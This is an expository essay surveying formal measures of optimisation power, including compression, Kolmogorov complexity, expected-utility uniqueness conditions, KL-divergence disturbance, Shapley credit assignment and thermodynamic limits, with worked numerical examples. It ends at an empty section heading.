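Tidying the untidy room saves 2 bits on the first scale and 4 on the second, although the robot has done the same work. Wentworth had noticed that α could take any positive value without affecting behaviour. He also told a reader that compression gives a meaningful sense in which changes are large or small, but the table shows that this is true only once α is fixed. One commenter suggested that real systems might have a natural scale, because they choose better options more often rather than always the best. Another asked where that scale would come from, and the discussion produced no answer.

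Outside resources also cause problems for the idea of compression. A reader asked Wentworth to imagine a wall with ten rows of ten cubby-holes, and ten heavy rocks to put in them. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row and another wants them in the top row. If the rocks are interchangeable and each hole takes one, there are about 17 trillion arrangements. Either result picks out one of them, so both are worth about 44 bits, even though filling the top row takes much more work.

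Wentworth replied that we had left out part of the system. The energy that lifts the rocks could have been used for something else, so we should include the rest of the world in the description and count the lost opportunities there. The reader answered that the number of bits still wouldn't measure the effort. With the same energy, a robot might turn one huge die to a chosen face or turn a thousand small ones. The huge die counts for about 2.6 bits and the small ones for about 2,585 in total. The reader is right, though Wentworth's reply does show what a whole-system measure would need to include.

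### Falling complexity

Alex Altair has tried to do without a chosen code. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he said that a whole system does the optimising, meaning that its state moves up an ordering. This shifts the emphasis from his 2012 questions about what it means for an optimiser to be absent.

If any ordering will do, however, we could decide afterwards that a system was aiming for whatever state it reached. We could credit the wind with a great success for blowing leaves into a heap, just by choosing an ordering that ranks that exact heap highest. Altair discusses this problem in an unfinished draft, *Detecting optimization*, and compares it to tossing a coin. A fair coin has the same chance of producing twenty heads as any other sequence of twenty tosses, about 1 in a million, yet twenty heads makes us suspect a trick.

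Suppose we thought beforehand that one coin in 10,000 always lands heads. After twenty heads in a row, the odds are about 105 to 1 that we have one of those coins. If we saw an irregular sequence instead, we could imagine a coin that always produces that sequence. But there are over a million possible sequences of twenty flips, so we should have thought any one of these imagined coins extremely unlikely. In the same way, a state with a simple pattern is evidence that something caused the pattern, and an irregular state usually isn't.

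Altair defines "simple" using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols. A row of a million switches that are all on has low complexity, because a short program can print "on" a million times. A typical random row of the same length has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that produces it is much shorter than a list of the settings. Altair suggests that a system is being objectively optimised if the complexity of its state is falling. He argues that the targets of real optimisers should be fairly simple, because an optimiser that stores its target has to fit inside the system it is optimising.

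Dingle and Hutter (2026) offer some independent support in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*. They argue that the extreme solutions to an optimisation problem are more likely than other solutions to have low complexity, though only under certain circumstances.

The proposal still has serious problems. The complexity of a string depends on the programming language (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025, *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*). The choice of language matters little for a million switches but a great deal for twelve, since a language could have a one-symbol command for any row we like. The measure also can't distinguish success from failure. If the planner wants a million switches on and a fault turns them all off, the complexity falls by about as much as if the planner had succeeded.

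Some goals require complexity to rise. A reader of Wentworth's post imagined someone who keeps pigeons and wants a wall with as many holes as possible. Each extra hole allows more arrangements, so a wall with many holes generally takes longer to describe than a blank one. Wentworth answered that we can choose a code in which blank walls have even longer descriptions. Altair can't give this answer because he wanted a measure that doesn't depend on a chosen code. If the pigeon keeper drills holes at irregular intervals, the work would be the opposite of optimisation under a measure based on falling complexity.

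Altair presents all this as work in progress. In his next draft, *Inferring minimizers*, he asks how the comparison with coins applies to systems that change over time, but covers only what he calls the easy case.

### A pattern placed in the world

Orseau and Ring keep an agent in their theory but remove its special status by making it part of the world, which stores and runs it and can change or destroy it. Legg and Hutter's measure sets no limit on how long an agent can compute. Stuart Russell's earlier theory of bounded optimality limits the agent to what a given machine can do in the time available, but it still treats agent and environment as separate.

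Their formula for an agent's value is:

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)], summed over all possible πₜ

Here πₜ is the agent's state at step t, and ρ is the probability that the world will turn the agent's history so far into that state. The utility function u assigns the history a value between 0 and 1, γₜ is the weight of step t, and the weights add up to 1. The formula adds the weighted utility of the next step to the value of everything that follows, and averages over what the world might do. The best agent is the initial pattern π₁ with the highest value among all patterns no longer than a fixed number of bits.

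The limit on length applies only at the start. If the pattern later copies itself, gains memory or acquires a faster computer, these changes affect the score only through their effects on utility. The formula doesn't need a separate time limit, because the world determines how fast the agent runs.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules about their neighbours. The agent begins as a small square of cells, part of which is its "heart". Utility is 1 at each step while the heart keeps its pattern, and 0 otherwise. Patterns called gliders can cross the grid and destroy the heart, so a good agent has to avoid them. If we weight 1,000 steps equally and the heart lasts for 600, the agent's value is 0.6.

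Once the grid starts running, the agent may drift away from its original square or mix with the cells around it. Orseau and Ring say that the boundary between the agent and the environment "may quickly blur or disappear", and they don't specify where it is after that. Their formula doesn't require a boundary, because the utility function can depend on any part of the grid, or all of it.

This handles resources that a system acquires elegantly, but it doesn't fully settle how to count those it starts with. If the length limit leaves room for a planner but not its machine, the machine is part of the surroundings. The identical planners then get different scores if ρ describes the room each one is in, and the same score if ρ is a mixture of both rooms. Orseau and Ring allow ρ to be a broad mixture of possible worlds or an accurate model of one. A limit in bits also does little to restrict energy,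 since describing a charged battery need not take more bits than describing a flat one.

### The program and the battery

Suppose a robot can put ten misplaced objects back on a single charge. Its owner could fit a battery with twice the capacity, or install a program that plans better routes and uses half as much energy per object. Either change would let the robot put back twenty. Flint's robustness rises by the same amount in both cases, so a score for the whole room can't show whether the improvement came from the program or the battery.

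Flint would probably accept this, since he doesn't expect every question about parts to have an answer. That seems right for the planet and its star. But the robot's owner has to decide whether to pay for a battery or a programmer, and anyone who wants to know how capable the program is needs more than the room's score.

The system itself also needs a boundary. In any sealed chamber, the power source eventually runs down and everything decays, so strictly speaking no such system stays at its target. Flint suggests either assuming an external power source or considering only what the system does up to some time T. Choosing between these means deciding whether the battery is part of the system, and the choice can change the result. Suppose the robot's battery lasts eight hours and we scatter the objects after ten. If T is a full day, the room stays untidy, whereas the robot tidies it again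 if we assume external power.

Even if we include everything, we still have to choose which part of the system to measure. Flint concludes that the universe as a whole is at most an extremely weak optimising system, because nearly all its possible states are already close to the disordered state it is moving towards. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* makes the related point that optimisation can reduce the entropy only of a subsystem. Similarly, in a closed system with reversible laws, a large fall in complexity can happen only in part of the system. Someone who knew the laws and the elapsed time could work out the earlier state of the whole from the later one, so a short description of the later state would also give a short description of the earlier one.

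The best reply is to score the whole system first and compare its parts afterwards. One way to compare them is to try a part in other environments, as Altair suggests. He adds that we can look inside the part for sensors, a stored goal and some means of acting. For example, if we swap the two planners, the rooms keep their scores of 12 bits and 1 bit, but if we swap the machines, the scores switch too. This shows that the difference is in the machines, without our having to decide in advance which part of the room was the agent.

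The same approach helps with Filan's examples. One of his commenters imagined a super-intelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms that tries to stay on its bottle. On a quiet shelf, it does no better than an ordinary cap, but it would stay on in many situations where an ordinary one would come off. Surgeons could transplant the liver into a monk who has given away all his money, and it would support a life of poverty just as well. The reviewer of Flint's essay makes variety part of the definition of agency. On the reviewer's account, an agent can steer many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in, and this takes learning as well as optimisation.

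Exchanging parts works only if the parts can be removed and fitted elsewhere, and most parts of a tree can't be. It may also fail to give each part a fixed share of the credit. Running its old program, the robot puts back ten objects with the old battery and twenty with the new one. Running the better program, it puts back twenty and forty, so the new battery adds ten objects under the old program and twenty under the better one.

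## Can any measure be unique?

In the robot example, the new battery's share of the credit depends on how we calculate it. A proof that only one method is reasonable would help. We would list the properties any sensible measure must have, then show that only one formula has them. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) contains a proof of this kind for information.

### Why entropy has one formula

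Shannon wanted a number, H, to measure how uncertain we are about which of several events will happen when we know only their probabilities. He required H to be continuous, so that a tiny change in the probabilities makes only a tiny change in H. If the events are equally likely, H should increase with the number of events. If we split a choice into stages, H for the whole choice should equal the sum of the H values for each stage, weighted by the probability of reaching that stage.

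His example has three events with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. We could instead toss a fair coin to decide between the first event and the other two. If the result is the other two, we then choose between them with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty and the later choice about 0.92. Since we need the later choice only half the time, the total is 1.46 bits.

The rule about stages forces H to be a logarithm. Picking one of eight equally likely events is the same as choosing between two halves three times in a row, so it must have three times the uncertainty of a single coin toss. Unequal probabilities follow by grouping. If we sort six equally likely events into groups of three, two and one, picking an event involves log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. Picking within a group accounts for 1.13 bits on average, which leaves about 1.46 bits for the choice of group, the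 same as before. The only formula that meets all the requirements is:

H = −K × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, summed over all events i

K is a positive constant that sets the unit, much as we can give a length in metres or feet.

Before Shannon, "information" was a vague word. Afterwards, people could measure it in bits in any setting. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* begins with the hope that the same might be done for "optimisation".

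Decision theory offers some precedent. *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (2010) and *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) both assume that an event's utility depends only on how probable the decision-maker makes it, that more probable events have higher utility, and that gains in utility add up. Suppose someone has coffee half the time, and a croissant with a quarter of those coffees. The probability of having both is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. Because the probabilities multiply while the utilities add, utility must be proportional to the logarithm of probability. A conversion factor, α, remains free, as it did in Wentworth's account of optimisation as compression. But these theorems give a way to infer what someone values from how they behave. They include no baseline, so we can't use them to measure how much the person has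 changed the world.

Shannon wrote that his theory didn't need his uniqueness theorem, and that the real justification for his definitions would "reside in their implications". For example, a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time has an entropy of 0.81 bits per toss. A thousand tosses have 2^1000 possible sequences, but nearly all the probability belongs to roughly 2^811 of them, so about 811 bits are usually enough to record what happened. Even a unique measure of optimisation would need a use like this to be worth having.

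### Six conditions

In August 2023, MacDermott and his co-author Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel wrote down what they wanted from a measure. Their score depends on the baseline distribution p, the achieved distribution pₐ and a utility function u over a finite set of outcomes. They set six formal conditions:

1. A small change in p, pₐ or u makes only a small change in the score.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
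3. Adding the same number to every utility doesn't change it either.
4. The score is zero if p and pₐ have the same expected utility.
5. For a given p and u, a higher achieved expected utility means a higher score. This is strict monotonicity.
6. If a random draw decides between two achieved distributions, the score is the average of their two scores, weighted by the chance of each. This is convex-linearity.

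Conditions 2 and 3 are there because only ratios of differences in utility are meaningful. Conditions 4 and 5 together make the score positive when things get better and negative when they get worse. Condition 6 lets us trace the score back to individual outcomes, just as entropy is an average of the information in individual events.

They added an informal requirement that the measure be "interesting and not weird". A measure is weird if something irrelevant can wreck it, such as a terrible outcome that never happens. It is uninteresting if we learn nothing from it that we couldn't have learned from the utilities directly.

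As written, the formal conditions clash in one case. Suppose we keep halving all the utilities. Condition 2 keeps the score the same at every step, but in the limit all the utilities are equal, and condition 4 makes the score zero. The score would have to jump, which condition 1 forbids. We can avoid this by excluding utility functions that give every outcome the same utility, since they leave nothing to optimise.

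### Only expected utility survives

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's Proposition 1 states that a measure meets the six conditions only if it is the expected value, under pₐ, of some rescaled version of u. In other words, it has to take this form:

score = (expected utility achieved − expected utility under the baseline) / s

Here s is a positive number that sets the scale. It can depend on p and u, but not on what the optimiser achieved.

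We can follow the proof with three outcomes, bad (utility 0), fair (utility 3) and good (utility 4). By condition 6, the score of any uncertain result is the average of the scores of its possible outcomes, so we need to find only three scores.

A guaranteed fair outcome has a utility of 3, and so does a gamble with a 3/4 chance of the good outcome and a 1/4 chance of the bad one. The two must have the same score. If the gamble scored higher, we could make its good outcome very slightly less likely. Its expected utility would drop below 3, but by condition 1 it would still score higher than the fair outcome, which breaks condition 5. If the gamble scored lower, we could make its good outcome slightly more likely and reach the same contradiction.

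Under condition 6, the fair outcome's score must then lie three quarters of the way from the bad outcome's score to the good one's, just as its utility does. With more outcomes, the same reasoning determines where each one's score lies between those of the worst and the best. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel get this step from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a standard result about choices between gambles.

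Condition 4 requires the baseline to score zero. If all three outcomes are equally likely under the baseline, its expected utility is 7/3, so the bad, fair and good outcomes score −7/3, 2/3 and 5/3, each divided by s. Conditions 2 and 3 require s to double when we double the utilities and to stay the same when we add a constant to them. The only other requirement is that s vary continuously.

This is much more freedom than Shannon's K allows, because K is a single constant, while s can be a different number for every baseline. The table compares two achievements under three choices of s. One is reaching the good outcome when all three outcomes were equally likely. The other is reaching the fair outcome when the baseline was a 9/10 chance of bad and a 1/10 chance of good.

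| What s is | Good outcome, even baseline | Fair outcome, poor baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Best utility minus worst | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Standard deviation of utility under the baseline | 0.98 | 2.17 |
| Best utility minus the baseline's expected utility | 1.00 | 0.72 |

All three choices meet the six conditions, except with baselines that would make s zero. They rank any two achievements that share a baseline in the same order, since s is then the same for both, but they rank the two achievements in the table differently because those baselines differ.

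The informal requirement rules out some choices. If we add an impossible outcome with a utility of −996, the difference between the best and worst utilities rises from 4 to 1,000, and the 0.42 in the table falls to about 0.002. The impossible outcome doesn't affect the other two choices. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had already recommended both, and had also recommended not using bits whenever utilities matter.

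MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel accept that some cleverer s might still be interesting. They regard their result as moderately strong evidence against this, and suggest that utility functions may already be the concept they were looking for. That seems fair, because the proof rules out almost everything except expected utility in different units.

They also mention a possible extra condition, that the scores of successive steps should add up. If a gardener improves a garden in March and again in April, the two scores would sum to the score for both months. Gains in expected utility already add up, so the scores will too as long as s is the same in both months. The condition would therefore prevent s from depending on the baseline, leaving only one free unit for each utility function. The result would closely resemble Shannon's theorem, but the measure would be the gain in expected utility.

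### A better result with fewer bits

Yudkowsky's measure doesn't have this form, so it must break at least one of the conditions. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel show that it breaks monotonicity, using the same three utilities and equal baseline chances. The bad outcome scores 0 bits, the fair one 0.58 and the good one 1.58.

Suppose one system always gets the fair outcome, while another gets the bad outcome half the time and the good outcome the other half. The first system has a higher expected utility than the second (3 versus 2) but a lower average score (0.58 bits versus 0.79).

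This happens because an improvement's size in bits doesn't reflect how much utility it adds. Going from bad to fair is worth 0.58 bits and going from fair to good is worth 1 bit, although the first adds three times as much utility. The measure is also discontinuous. If we raise the fair outcome's utility from 3 towards 4, the good outcome stays at 1.58 bits until the two utilities are equal, then drops to 0.58.

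MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had tried to repair the measure in their first post. They replaced the share of baseline probability with the share of baseline utility, counted upwards from the worst outcome. The good outcome provides 4/7 of that utility, so it scores 0.81 bits. Adding an impossible outcome with a utility of −996 raises that score to 1.58 bits, almost exactly what Yudkowsky's measure gives. They had thought that a sufficiently terrible impossible outcome would instead drive every score towards zero. Their complaint still stands, because an impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score at all.

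Alex Altair's 2012 attempt fails in another way, by breaking condition 3. Adapted to this setting, it divides the gain in expected utility by the size of the baseline's expected utility. The good outcome scores 0.71, but adding 10 to every utility lowers its score to 0.14. His formula would make sense if utility had the natural zero he was considering at the time.

### Orderings or utilities?

Altair no longer thinks that utilities belong in the measure. In his introductory *Draft*, he writes that the ordering is "emphatically not a utility function". If he is right, failing condition 5 isn't a fault in Yudkowsky's measure, because the condition depends on the differences between outcomes having sizes.

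Altair accepts that agents need to know how much better one state is than another to choose between gambles. If five states are ranked from A, the worst, to E, the best, an agent can't use the ranking alone to choose between a 30 per cent chance of B with a 70 per cent chance of D, and a 40 per cent chance of A with a 60 per cent chance of E. But Altair works with systems that follow a single definite path, where this question doesn't come up.

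*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* argues that most real environments are uncertain, so we usually have to compare distributions of results. We could average the bits, but then we would be using them as a reward, and we would be back to maximising numbers instead of moving up an ordering. The steady and erratic systems show this. *Order-theoretic optimization* defends the use of orderings but accepts that comparing how strongly two systems optimise typically also requires something like a probability measure or a utility function.

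An ordering can still settle some comparisons between uncertain results. If, for each level of the ranking, one system is at least as likely as another to reach that level or higher, it has done at least as well, however large we take the differences between levels to be. Yudkowsky's average never ranks such a pair the wrong way round. The steady and erratic systems aren't such a pair, because the steady one is more likely to reach at least "fair" and the erratic one is more likely to reach "good".

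The ordering view has its own uniqueness argument for single outcomes. Suppose a score depends only on the baseline chance of doing at least as well, and a smaller chance means a higher score. Many formulas meet these conditions, but only a logarithm also makes the score for succeeding at two unconnected tasks equal the sum of the separate scores. For example, a 1 in 8 result scores 3 bits and a 1 in 4 result scores 2 bits. Their chances multiply to 1 in 32, which scores 5 bits. Yudkowsky's formula is therefore the only one that fits, up to the choice of unit. However, the argument takes the baseline chances as given, so we still need a way to determine them.

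### The least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on agent foundations, proposed keeping utilities and giving up condition 6. He starts from disturbance, a measure of how much an action changes the world, regardless of anyone's goals. The amount of optimisation is then the least disturbance that could have produced a result at least as good. If someone ransacks the house to find their keys when opening one drawer would have done as well, only the disturbance from opening the drawer counts as optimisation.

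MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measure disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives:

score = the smallest value of Σ p(x) × log₂ (p(x) / p′(x))

The sum covers all outcomes x, and p′ can be any distribution with an expected utility at least as high as the one achieved.

With only a good and a bad outcome, the calculation is short. Suppose the baseline chance of the good outcome is 1/2 and the system raises it to 3/4. The nearest distribution that does as well is the achieved one itself, so the score is:

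½ log₂ (½ ÷ ¾) + ½ log₂ (½ ÷ ¼) = −0.29 + 0.50 = 0.21 bits

If the baseline chance was 1/8, raising it to 3/4 scores more:

⅛ log₂ (⅛ ÷ ¾) + ⅞ log₂ (⅞ ÷ ¼) = −0.32 + 1.58 = 1.26 bits

When expected utility falls, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance needed to restore expected utility to its baseline. Lowering the chance from 3/4 to 1/2 therefore scores −0.21 bits.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel argue that the proposal meets the first five conditions. It breaks condition 6, however. Suppose the good and bad outcomes are equally likely at baseline, and a coin toss decides whether a system leaves those odds alone or guarantees the good outcome. The good outcome then has a 3/4 chance overall, so the score is 0.21 bits. But leaving the odds alone scores zero, and guaranteeing the good outcome scores infinity, because the formula would divide by a zero chance of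 the bad outcome. The average of these two scores is therefore infinite, which doesn't match the overall score.

That infinity is awkward because a robot that tidies a room without fail gets an infinite score whether the room would otherwise have been tidy half the time or almost never. The scores for successive steps also don't add up to the score for the whole change. Raising the chance of a tidy room from 1/8 to 1/2 scores 0.46 bits, and raising it from 1/2 to 3/4 scores another 0.21, for a total of 0.66 (summed before rounding). Going from 1/8 to 3/4 in one step scores 1.26 bits.

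The divergence isn't symmetrical, so we could also swap p and p′ in the formula. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel say that other notions of disturbance are possible, and the choice matters a lot when success is rare. In each row of the table, the system raises the chance of the good outcome to 3/4.

| Baseline chance | Garrabrant's score | Divergence swapped | Yudkowsky's average |
|---|---|---|---|
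| 1 in 2 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1 in 8 | 1.26 | 1.49 | 2.25 |
| 1 in 4,096 | 2.00 | 8.19 | 9.00 |

Garrabrant's score can't exceed 2 bits here, however unlikely the good outcome was initially. It rewards making failure rare, while the other two mostly reward hitting a target that is unlikely to be hit by chance. Both are reasonable things to measure, and the conditions don't rule out either.

### Difficulty and desirability

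One reader doubted that conditions 4 and 5 were reasonable. Suppose you want as much money as possible, and you can either take a menial job or rob someone at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, condition 5 gives it the higher score. But the robbery may well be harder to carry out, and the reader saw no reason to assume that it takes less optimisation.

The reply was that we may want to credit only useful optimisation. If you neither enjoy robbery nor make much money from it, your talent for it isn't very impressive. Garrabrant's measure is consistent with this view, since it counts the extra disturbance caused by the robbery as wasted effort.

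The reader's objection is a good argument against calling the score "power". Someone who can carry out the robbery has an ability that most job applicants lack, even if using it is a poor way to make money. We could keep condition 5 by saying that the score measures how well people served their goals on a particular occasion, but we would then learn little from it about what else they could have done.

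MacDermott's later paper with Fox and colleagues, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), proposes a measure that doesn't depend on how much a system gains. It measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it has a goal. In their example, a mouse finds cheese to its left or right and heads towards it 80 per cent of the time. For each possible level of success, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, then keep the one that best predicts the mouse. This prediction beats a coin toss by 0.19 in natural logarithms, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit. A mouse that always runs away from it scores the same, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

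MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utilities doesn't change their measure, that random behaviour scores zero, and that a system can't score anything for a goal it can't affect. They don't claim that it is the only measure with these properties. Its maximum score depends on how many decisions we attribute to the system. The planner that chooses between "on" and "off" makes one two-way decision, so it can score at most 1 bit. If we treat the planner and the strong machine as one system that makes twelve two-way decisions, it scores 12 bits. Yudkowsky's measure gave the same two figures.

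### What the conditions can't say about boundaries

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel don't discuss boundaries, so what follows is an inference from their conditions and not a result of theirs.

Their conditions take the baseline as given. Moving a boundary changes the baseline, because it changes what we remove or replace. None of the six conditions links the score under one boundary to the score under another. Condition 1 comes closest, but it applies only to small changes in the baseline, and moving a boundary can cause very large ones. For the strong machine, the baseline chance of a full row of switches is 1 in 4,096 if we replace both the planner and the machine, and 1 in 2 if we replace only the planner.

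Suppose a full row has a utility of 1 and anything else has 0. If s is the difference between the best and worst utilities, the pair scores 1.00 and the planner alone scores 0.50. If s is the standard deviation under the baseline, the pair scores 64 and the planner alone scores 1. If s is the distance from the baseline to the best utility, both score 1. This last choice gives a score of 1 to anything that always gets the best outcome, which is the only reason it seems to make the boundary irrelevant.

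No measure that meets conditions 4 and 5 can give the same score for every boundary if we build the baseline by replacing whatever is inside the boundary. Suppose a machine always turns on all twelve switches, whatever its planner commands. Replacing the planner's command with a coin toss changes nothing, so the planner scores zero by condition 4. If we replace the planner and the machine together, the baseline becomes a row of random switches. The actual expected utility is higher than this baseline's, so the pair must score above zero. The two scores differ under any such measure because each one measures the effect of removing something different.

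The baseline can account for energy in the same way. Altair's introductory *Draft* describes a rocket that carries samples back to Earth from another planet. We could start from complete ignorance and treat every place between the two planets as equally likely. Or we could assume that the fuel will release a certain amount of energy, and treat all the outcomes that release that much as equally likely. Under the second baseline, the rocket gets no credit for having fuel. Altair says there isn't always a clear, objective choice, and that it depends on what we want to measure against.

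### Credit depends on the order

If no condition on a single baseline can divide the credit, we might keep one baseline and add the parts one at a time. We can use random switches as the baseline for the room with the strong machine. Each switch in the opening run is then worth exactly one bit, and we can average over luck.

| What is in the room | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Neither part | about 1 bit |
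| Planner without the machine | about 1 bit |
| Machine under random commands | 6 bits |
| Planner and machine | 12 bits |

Random switches score about 1 bit because they sometimes begin with a short run. The planner alone does no better because it has nothing to command. Given random commands, the machine turns on the whole row half the time and scores nothing the other half.

The planner and the machine together add 11 bits to what chance provides, but how much each contributes depends on which we put in first. If we put in the planner first, it adds 0 bits and the machine then adds 11. If we put in the machine first, it adds 5 bits and the planner then adds 6.

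Altair's toolbox *Draft* suggests finding an optimiser by changing one part of a system at a time and rerunning it to see whether the optimisation survives. This works well for locating the important parts, since removing either the planner or the machine lowers the score a lot. But it doesn't divide the credit between them, because it treats each part as if it had been added last. Removing the planner lowers the score by 6 bits and removing the machine lowers it by 11, which makes 17 bits of credit for an 11-bit improvement.

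In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley offered a standard solution for dividing what a group earns by working together. His method averages each member's contribution over all the orders in which the group could form. The planner's Shapley value is the average of 0 and 6, or 3 bits, and the machine's is the average of 11 and 5, or 8 bits. These add up to the 11 bits we wanted to divide.

Shapley proved that his method is the only one that satisfies four axioms. The shares must add up to the total. Members who contribute equally in every combination get equal shares, and a member who never contributes anything gets nothing. If we combine two tasks, each member's share must be the sum of their shares in each.

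That last axiom is easy to doubt. We could instead divide the 11 bits in proportion to what each part adds on its own, which would give all of them to the machine and none to the planner. This method satisfies the other axioms, and someone who thinks a command is worthless without a machine to carry it out might prefer it. The Shapley value is unique only if we accept all the axioms, and the six conditions don't require us to.

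The values also depend on what we put in place of a missing part. If the machine gets no command instead of a random one, it might leave the switches to chance. Each part would then be useless without the other, and each would get 5.5 bits.

We also have to decide what counts as a single part, because that choice can change the values even when the equipment stays the same. Suppose the machine consists of a motor and a cable, and does nothing unless it has both. If we list them separately and go back to random commands, the planner, motor and cable can be added in six orders. The planner adds 6 bits in the two orders where it comes last and nothing in the other four, so its value falls from 3 bits to 2, while the motor and the cable get 4.5 bits each.

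## What physics says about energy and information

Listing a machine's motor and cable separately changes how much optimisation we attribute to the planner, but it doesn't change how much energy the room uses. If each bit of optimisation required a fixed number of joules, we could apply the same rate to every system, wherever we drew its boundary. Physics does set a minimum energy for reducing entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Shannon defined. It is less clear that this minimum also applies to optimisation.

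### The switch and the photon

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky imagines a switch that saves the world in position 1 and destroys it in position 0. Nobody knows which position it is in, so its entropy is 1 bit. Forcing it into position 1 reduces its entropy to zero. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so at least one bit must go elsewhere, perhaps as a single photon of waste heat that flies off into space.

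The switch had an even chance of being in position 1 anyway, so forcing it there scores 1 bit. The universe as a whole is no more orderly than before. The score is above zero only because the preference ordering ranks worlds by the switch and ignores the photon. Yudkowsky thinks all optimisation works like this, by moving entropy out of the things we care about and into things we don't. If our preferences didn't separate the two, he argues, the second law would rule out optimisation.

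One reader asked whether another mind might notice only the photon, and conclude that a "photon maximiser" had hit the switch by accident. The energy and entropy are the same on either view, so we can't use thermodynamics to choose between them. Yudkowsky's argument therefore needs a boundary too, but between the parts of the world that matter and the parts that don't, rather than between an optimiser and its surroundings.

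In this example, one bit of optimisation corresponds to one bit of entropy, but the two quantities usually differ. Suppose the switch had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being in position 1. Forcing it there counts as 10 bits of optimisation. But we were already nearly certain of its position, so its entropy was only about 0.011 bits, and forcing the switch can't remove more than that.

### The cost of erasing a bit

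The physicist Rolf Landauer put a price on erasure in 1961. Erasing a bit means putting it into a fixed state, whatever state it was in before. Two possible starting states become one, but the basic laws of physics are reversible, so the difference between them has to survive somewhere. In practice, it ends up as heat in the surroundings. The minimum heat for each random bit is:

heat = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Touchette and Lloyd note in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) that only one-to-one changes, which lose no information, are exempt from this minimum. For example, flipping a switch is exempt because it always takes 0 to 1 and 1 to 0, so we could work out the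 old position from the new one.

The minimum energy a machine must release per bit of its score varies from case to case. The machine that sets all twelve random switches has to release at least 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, twelve times as much as the machine that sets one, which matches their scores of 12 bits and 1 bit. But with the switch that was nearly certain to be in position 0, the minimum for a 10-bit result is only about 3 × 10⁻²³ joules, roughly a hundredth of the minimum for setting a single random switch.

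Landauer's bound also omits most of the energy people use. Lifting a 10-kilogram rock by one metre takes about 98 joules, enough for more than 10²² erasures at the bound, yet moving a rock from one known place to another needn't erase anything. The bound doesn't limit what a bit can do once someone has set it, either. The minimum heat for setting a switch is the same whether it controls a lamp or the gates of a dam.

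Even the minimum energy needed to erase a bit depends on the temperature of the surroundings. At 3 kelvin, it is a hundredth of what it is at 300 kelvin. A cold place to release heat is therefore a resource, and we would still have to decide whether it belongs to the optimiser. The lower bound assumes that we have already separated the bit from the surroundings that absorb its heat.

### What a controller gains by looking

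A person who wants a switch in position 1 can force it there without looking, or look first and flip it only if it is in position 0. Engineers call the first method open-loop control and the second closed-loop, or feedback, control. *Proof Explained*, an online guide to Touchette and Lloyd's theorem about the difference between them, uses the names "blind" and "sighted".

The theorem concerns a system whose state changes from X to X′ when a controller in state C acts on it. H is entropy, and the reduction in entropy is ΔH = H(X) − H(X′). The mutual information, I(X; C), is the amount that knowing the controller's state would reduce our uncertainty about the system's initial state. It is zero for a blind controller. For a sighted one:

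ΔH (sighted) ≤ largest ΔH (blind) + I(X; C)

Each bit of information a controller has about a system can add at most one bit to the largest entropy reduction possible without information. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* specifies that this largest reduction is taken over every possible starting distribution, not just the one the informed controller faced.

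The proof treats a sighted controller as a collection of blind ones. For any given action, the sighted controller does what a blind controller that always took that action would do, but from a narrower range of starting states. In each case, it can't remove more entropy than the blind maximum. The narrowing accounts for I(X; C) bits on average, so a sighted controller can remove at most I(X; C) bits more than that maximum.

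Suppose a switch is equally likely to be in either position, and the controller can only leave it or flip it. Neither action reduces the entropy of any starting distribution, so the most entropy a blind controller can remove is zero. A controller that sees the switch's position gathers 1 bit of information and can always put the switch in position 1, which removes 1 bit of entropy. If its sensor is wrong one time in ten, it gathers only 0.53 bits. The switch then ends up in the wrong position one time in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, so the controller has removed 0.53 bits. With either sensor, the controller removes as much entropy as the limit allows.

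Information isn't enough by itself, since a controller that measures the switch's position perfectly could still choose its actions at random. It also isn't always necessary, since a controller that could force the switch into position 1 would remove the whole bit without measuring anything.

Touchette and Lloyd also tested the limit on a harder case, the logistic map, a short formula that produces chaotic sequences of numbers. At one setting they used, uncertainty about the next number grows by about 0.59 bits per step, so a controller has to gather at least that much information per step to stop the growth. To keep the number within an interval 0.03 wide, its sensor has to locate the number to within about 0.02. In simulations with about 10,000 trajectories, no controller exceeded the limit. A sensor that divided the line into equal intervals came close to it, while one with random noise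 fell well short.

How the theorem separates equipment from skill depends on where we draw the boundary between the controller and the system. The blind maximum seems to measure equipment because it depends only on the available actions, and the other term seems to measure skill because it depends on what the controller observes. Suppose the strong machine responds to "on" by inspecting all twelve switches and flipping any that are off. If we treat the planner as the controller, the machine is part of the system's response to a command, and the planner removes 12 bits blindly. If we treat the machine in the same room as the controller, its actions are flips, which remove nothing blindly, so all 12 bits depend on information.

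### Information and work

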